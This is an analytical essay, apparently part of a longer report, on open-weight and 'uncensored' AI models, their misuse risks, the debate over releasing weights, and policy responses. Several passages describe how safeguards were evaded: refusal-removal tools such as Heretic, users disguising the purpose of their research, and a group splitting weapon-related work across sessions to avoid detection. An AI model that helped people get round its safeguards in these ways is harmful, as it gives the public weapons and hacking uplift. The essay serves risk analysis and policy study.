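OpenAI examined the question in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before anyone else could. Its researchers trained one version, which had access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking exercises. They then compared both versions with other open and closed models.

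The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model may have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI's test was a better check of the worst case than a handful of prompts. The company assumed that somebody would alter the model and tested an altered version, so its result did not depend on refusals. However, it was judging its own product against its own threshold. It also measured the model's scores rather than what a person could do with its help, so a low score is reassuring only if the evaluation tests the skills an attacker would need.

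Hong and colleagues addressed that question more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

Of the three studies, this one provides the strongest evidence on tacit skill, because the novices had to do the work and not just describe it. It supports those who doubted that good answers from a chatbot would turn a beginner into a competent biologist. But the chatbot may still have helped. "No significant difference" means that chance could explain whatever gap there was between the groups, and a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The result also applies only to novices. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of a plan might benefit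 more, since a chatbot can supply facts more easily than practice.

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to July 2025 to July 2026. The models in the trial date from the start of that period and evidently did not supply "all the missing pieces" to beginners. Anthropic's own account is partly consistent with this, describing two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "well below" the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

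By September 2026, however, Anthropic was contrasting those models with its current ones, which it said could help with a much wider range of work. A trial of mid-2025 models can't show what the models of late 2026 add. It is a better guide to open-weight models, which trailed the closed ones by less than a year. The open models of mid-2026 were probably about as capable as the closed models of mid-2025, so the trial gives some reassurance about the uncensored models that people could download in mid-2026, but less about later ones.

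### Reported misuse

Reports of misuse are few, and most are hard to interpret. In a May 2026 NPR report published by Michigan Public, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack on a building in the United States. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but if it is true, they wanted more than instructions for making explosives, because they asked about a specific target.

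The same report gives a few other examples. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, Weidmann's program for removing refusals. Several accounts on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024. In April 2026 members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of such models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, afterwards spoke of people using the software to build weapons of mass destruction. A demonstration of what a model will write can't show that the weapon would work.

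Much more detail is available about Claude, because Anthropic can see how people use it. In September 2026 the company published cases from the previous eight months. McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that five involved biology. The users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties. Anthropic said the work "could" support the development of biological weapons, but did not say that it had.

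Part of the uncertainty arises because the same biology experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. In a passage quoted by Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic said that sophisticated users exploit this to keep "plausible deniability". A model trained to refuse obviously malicious requests won't stop someone who avoids making them, so the blatant prompts in the experiment by Gopal and colleagues were a poor imitation of a careful attacker's.

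The October 2026 CBS News explainer *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* opens with the Claude case, which fits the headline poorly because Claude is a closed model. Anthropic noticed the activity and blocked the accounts, which the maker of a downloaded model could not have done. The case shows that guardrails fail on closed models too, and that a company monitoring its own servers can sometimes catch what the guardrails miss.

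As a result, the public record is also lopsided. Nearly all the detailed cases concern closed models because nobody can compile such a list for models that people run at home. The shortage of confirmed cases involving uncensored models and the few boasts in chat rooms are both weak evidence of how dangerous those models are.

Anthropic also described six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group spread the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the aim. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Its members already had the hardware and relevant expertise, so they were not novices.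 Claude seems to have saved them skilled labour, which is different from the kind of help Amodei and Bengio had emphasised in 2023.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. In one of the Chinese cases, a person building software to plan attacks on air defences had connected it to a second AI model, which ran on an internal network out of Anthropic's reach.

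## Whether model weights should be released

Anthropic could at least ban the group in Yemen. A company that has published a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model, cut them off or stop them from removing its refusals. A release also has no "undo" function, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Deleting the original file leaves every copy intact.

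Releasing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. When OpenAI fixes a flaw in ChatGPT, every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one.

A developer that is unsure whether to release its model's weights has a reason to wait, because it can still publish them later. But waiting also has drawbacks, mostly for the researchers and small firms that would have used the model.

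### The positions of 2023

Meta became more open after the LLaMA leak. On 18 July 2023, 16 days after the Times article appeared, it released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download. The licence allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies and prohibited uses such as developing weapons, though a licence does little to stop someone willing to break it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that openness speeds up innovation and that it improves safety because more people can look for faults and fix them.

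Other supporters of release argued that people could run an open-weight model without sending their questions to a company, and that researchers could study its internal workings, which they usually can't do through a website. They also argued that competitors could build on it, so a few laboratories wouldn't end up controlling a technology that everyone depends on. This prediction has held up well. Björkegren cites two studies which found that people could use open-weight models at prices 70 to 90 per cent below those of equally capable closed ones. Meta had its own reasons for favouring release, since it made its money from advertising and lost less by giving a model away than OpenAI would have.

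Six weeks before Llama 2 came out, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. The two led the subcommittee that would hold the July hearing. They criticised Meta for distributing LLaMA with so few protections and asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand. They feared fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. As an example, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to compose a note from a supposed son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The example was weak because any con artist can write such a note. Their question about Meta's risk assessment was stronger and did not depend on it.

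Seger and colleagues made a more careful case for restraint in September 2023. They accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They worried about much more capable models that developers might build soon, which could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

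Seger and colleagues argued mainly that AI models differ from ordinary open-source software. When a programmer publishes code, a stranger who finds a security hole can often write a fix for everyone to install, so openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. With a model, attackers can remove the safeguards and train in new abilities, while defenders struggle to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to every user. The researchers therefore expected openness to favour attackers more as models improved.

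Whether releasing model weights helps defenders probably depends on the threat. A company can use a downloaded model to find and fix security flaws in its own software, perhaps before an attacker finds them. A downloaded model seems less likely to protect a city from a new virus in time.

As alternatives to keeping everything secret, Seger and colleagues suggested staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for trouble, and structured access, in which approved researchers and auditors can examine a model more closely than customers can while the weights stay on the company's servers. To address the concentration of power, they proposed giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines where the stakes were high enough.

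These alternatives would preserve much of the research benefit, although researchers would still need the company's permission. They would do less for someone who wants privacy, and almost nothing for Hartford or Weidmann, who object to a company making the decision at all.

### Hartford's prediction and what followed

Hartford had said that nobody could stop uncensored models, and so far nobody has. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted those on Hugging Face. It searched for 55 words and phrases that suggest a model is uncensored, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates, about 30 per cent of which were rejected as false matches.

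The researchers were left with 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are versions shrunk or converted to run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 for each original. Until November 2025, makers published about 89 originals a month. Then Weidmann released Heretic, which automates the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

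Most of the people making copies had not made the originals, and three accounts had made 52 per cent of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. According to 10a Labs, further copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

The researchers also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. Dolphin, a family of models that Hartford made after WizardLM-Uncensored, accounted for 30 per cent of them. Much of its popularity comes from being easy to get, since Ollama, a program for running models at home, offers it in its standard catalogue. Hartford also has paying customers, including Venice.ai, which sells access to mainstream and uncensored models and commissioned a version of Dolphin from him.

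GPT-5 classed a quarter of the applications (411) as explicitly malicious. The category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a phrase vague enough to include material that is merely distasteful. The rest were ambiguous, meaning people could use them for good or ill.

The census has other weaknesses. A keyword search misses models whose makers don't advertise what they have done, and the researchers did not look at private collections or at rival sites such as China's ModelScope. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. The census also counts repositories (the online folders that hold a model or program), not users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks. An average of seven stars each suggests that few people use most of these programs.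 The models also tend to be small, with 41 per cent of the entries having three to eight billion parameters, about the size of the model behind FreedomGPT. The census is good evidence that there are many uncensored models, but it gives little indication of how much harm they do.

Models described as "uncensored" still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, so a refusal like the one the Times got from WizardLM-Uncensored would not have been unusual two years later.

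By August 2024, Age of AI was promoting FreedomGPT as a shop for many models, including those of its rivals. *FreedomGPT forces AI rivals to collaborate* (Harris, 2024), a promotional article, described a feature that combined answers from competing companies' systems, and listed ChatGPT 4 beside Age of AI's own Liberty. People could pay by letting their idle computers answer other users' questions, which would earn a typical user tokens worth about $5 of credit a day. The original promise was that conversations would never leave the user's machine, but questions sent to other users' computers or to OpenAI do leave it.

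The history supports Hartford on models that are already public, but it provides little evidence about future ones, because no government has seriously tried to stop companies from publishing them. Hartford and the other makers depend on those companies, since they alter models that the companies spent millions of dollars training. Meta, Google and Mistral supplied 84 per cent of the identifiable Western models in the census, and Alibaba supplied 80 per cent of the Chinese ones. If these four stopped publishing weights, people could keep altering the old models, but they would have far fewer strong new ones.

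### What developers and hosts have tried

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so further training can bring it out again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about risky biology removed.

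A program first checked each document against a list of terms. In the strictest version, the team discarded every document that contained at least two of them, between eight and nine per cent of the total. In a less strict version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

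The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did badly on these and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. To simulate an attack, the team trained the filtered models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens of text over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted this training substantially. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

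O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user supplies it or the model finds it through a search tool. They also admitted that 10,000 steps is not very many, and thought an attacker's main difficulty might be getting good training text. The harmless biology questions and documents they used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

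Filtering also does little to prevent most of what the Times reported. It works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but when other teams filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. A developer might be able to keep a model from learning virology, but not from learning how to insult people or lie about vaccines.

Developers can also test a model before they publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test should cover the most dangerous version somebody could make, because that version will exist soon after release. A single skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. The paper therefore recommends a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for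 closed ones, and says developers should suspend a release that crosses a red line.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the model GLM-5.3, wrote the framework together, and they present GLM-5.3's release as an example to follow. Z.AI let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then offered it online, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

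*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and with its restrictions removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other people were already advertising altered copies of the model for hacking. The staged release may have given defenders a useful head start, but it did not change what anyone could do with the model once the weights were out.

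Hugging Face, which hosts model files, has a policy forbidding models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking. The same account continued to offer another altered GLM-5.3, and in July the site had held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored". Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and left the others.

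The policy allows for that distinction, since a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". But a rule about purpose mainly catches developers who state a bad one, and a developer can avoid it by giving the model a less provocative name.

Removals might still have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the altered model to everybody. A few accounts make most of the copies, so a host could considerably reduce the supply by acting against them. This would also affect a lot of harmless work. One of the three largest copiers has converted more than 26,000 models, and only six per cent of its output is uncensored.

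### Government policy

In an executive order in October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study AI models with widely available weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, but not to restrict the weights at that time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models more strongly than the report had. It called for the government to encourage them, partly so that American ones would become the world's standard.

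A year later the administration arranged for the government to test powerful models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the framework was voluntary, covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and exempted American open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

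If the aim is safety, the exemption looks backwards, because open models, unlike closed ones, can't be corrected after release. The best defence of the exemption is that open models are less advanced. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Tests of closed models would then give the government a few months' warning of what open ones could soon do. That warning would get shorter as the gap narrowed, and there would be none if an open model came out ahead.

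On 24 July 2026, 32 firms and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked US policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. In their statement, summarised in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Several signatories sell chips or computing power to people who run such models.

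Stricter laws from Congress would face legal doubts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Export controls face a more practical problem, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

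The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people like Hartford will rarely have these duties.

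China may matter more than either, because most of the capable open-weight models now come from there. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and secure, controllable AI. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two goals. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not online access to them.

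According to Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft restrictions would apply to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best. Some leading open models meet one of these tests, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they would be exempt because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

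The proposal could still affect future models. Six days after it was made, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An opinion article in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), took the proposal as a sign that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but wanted everyone to know that it could. If it ever did, the makers of uncensored models would still have every Chinese model published before then.
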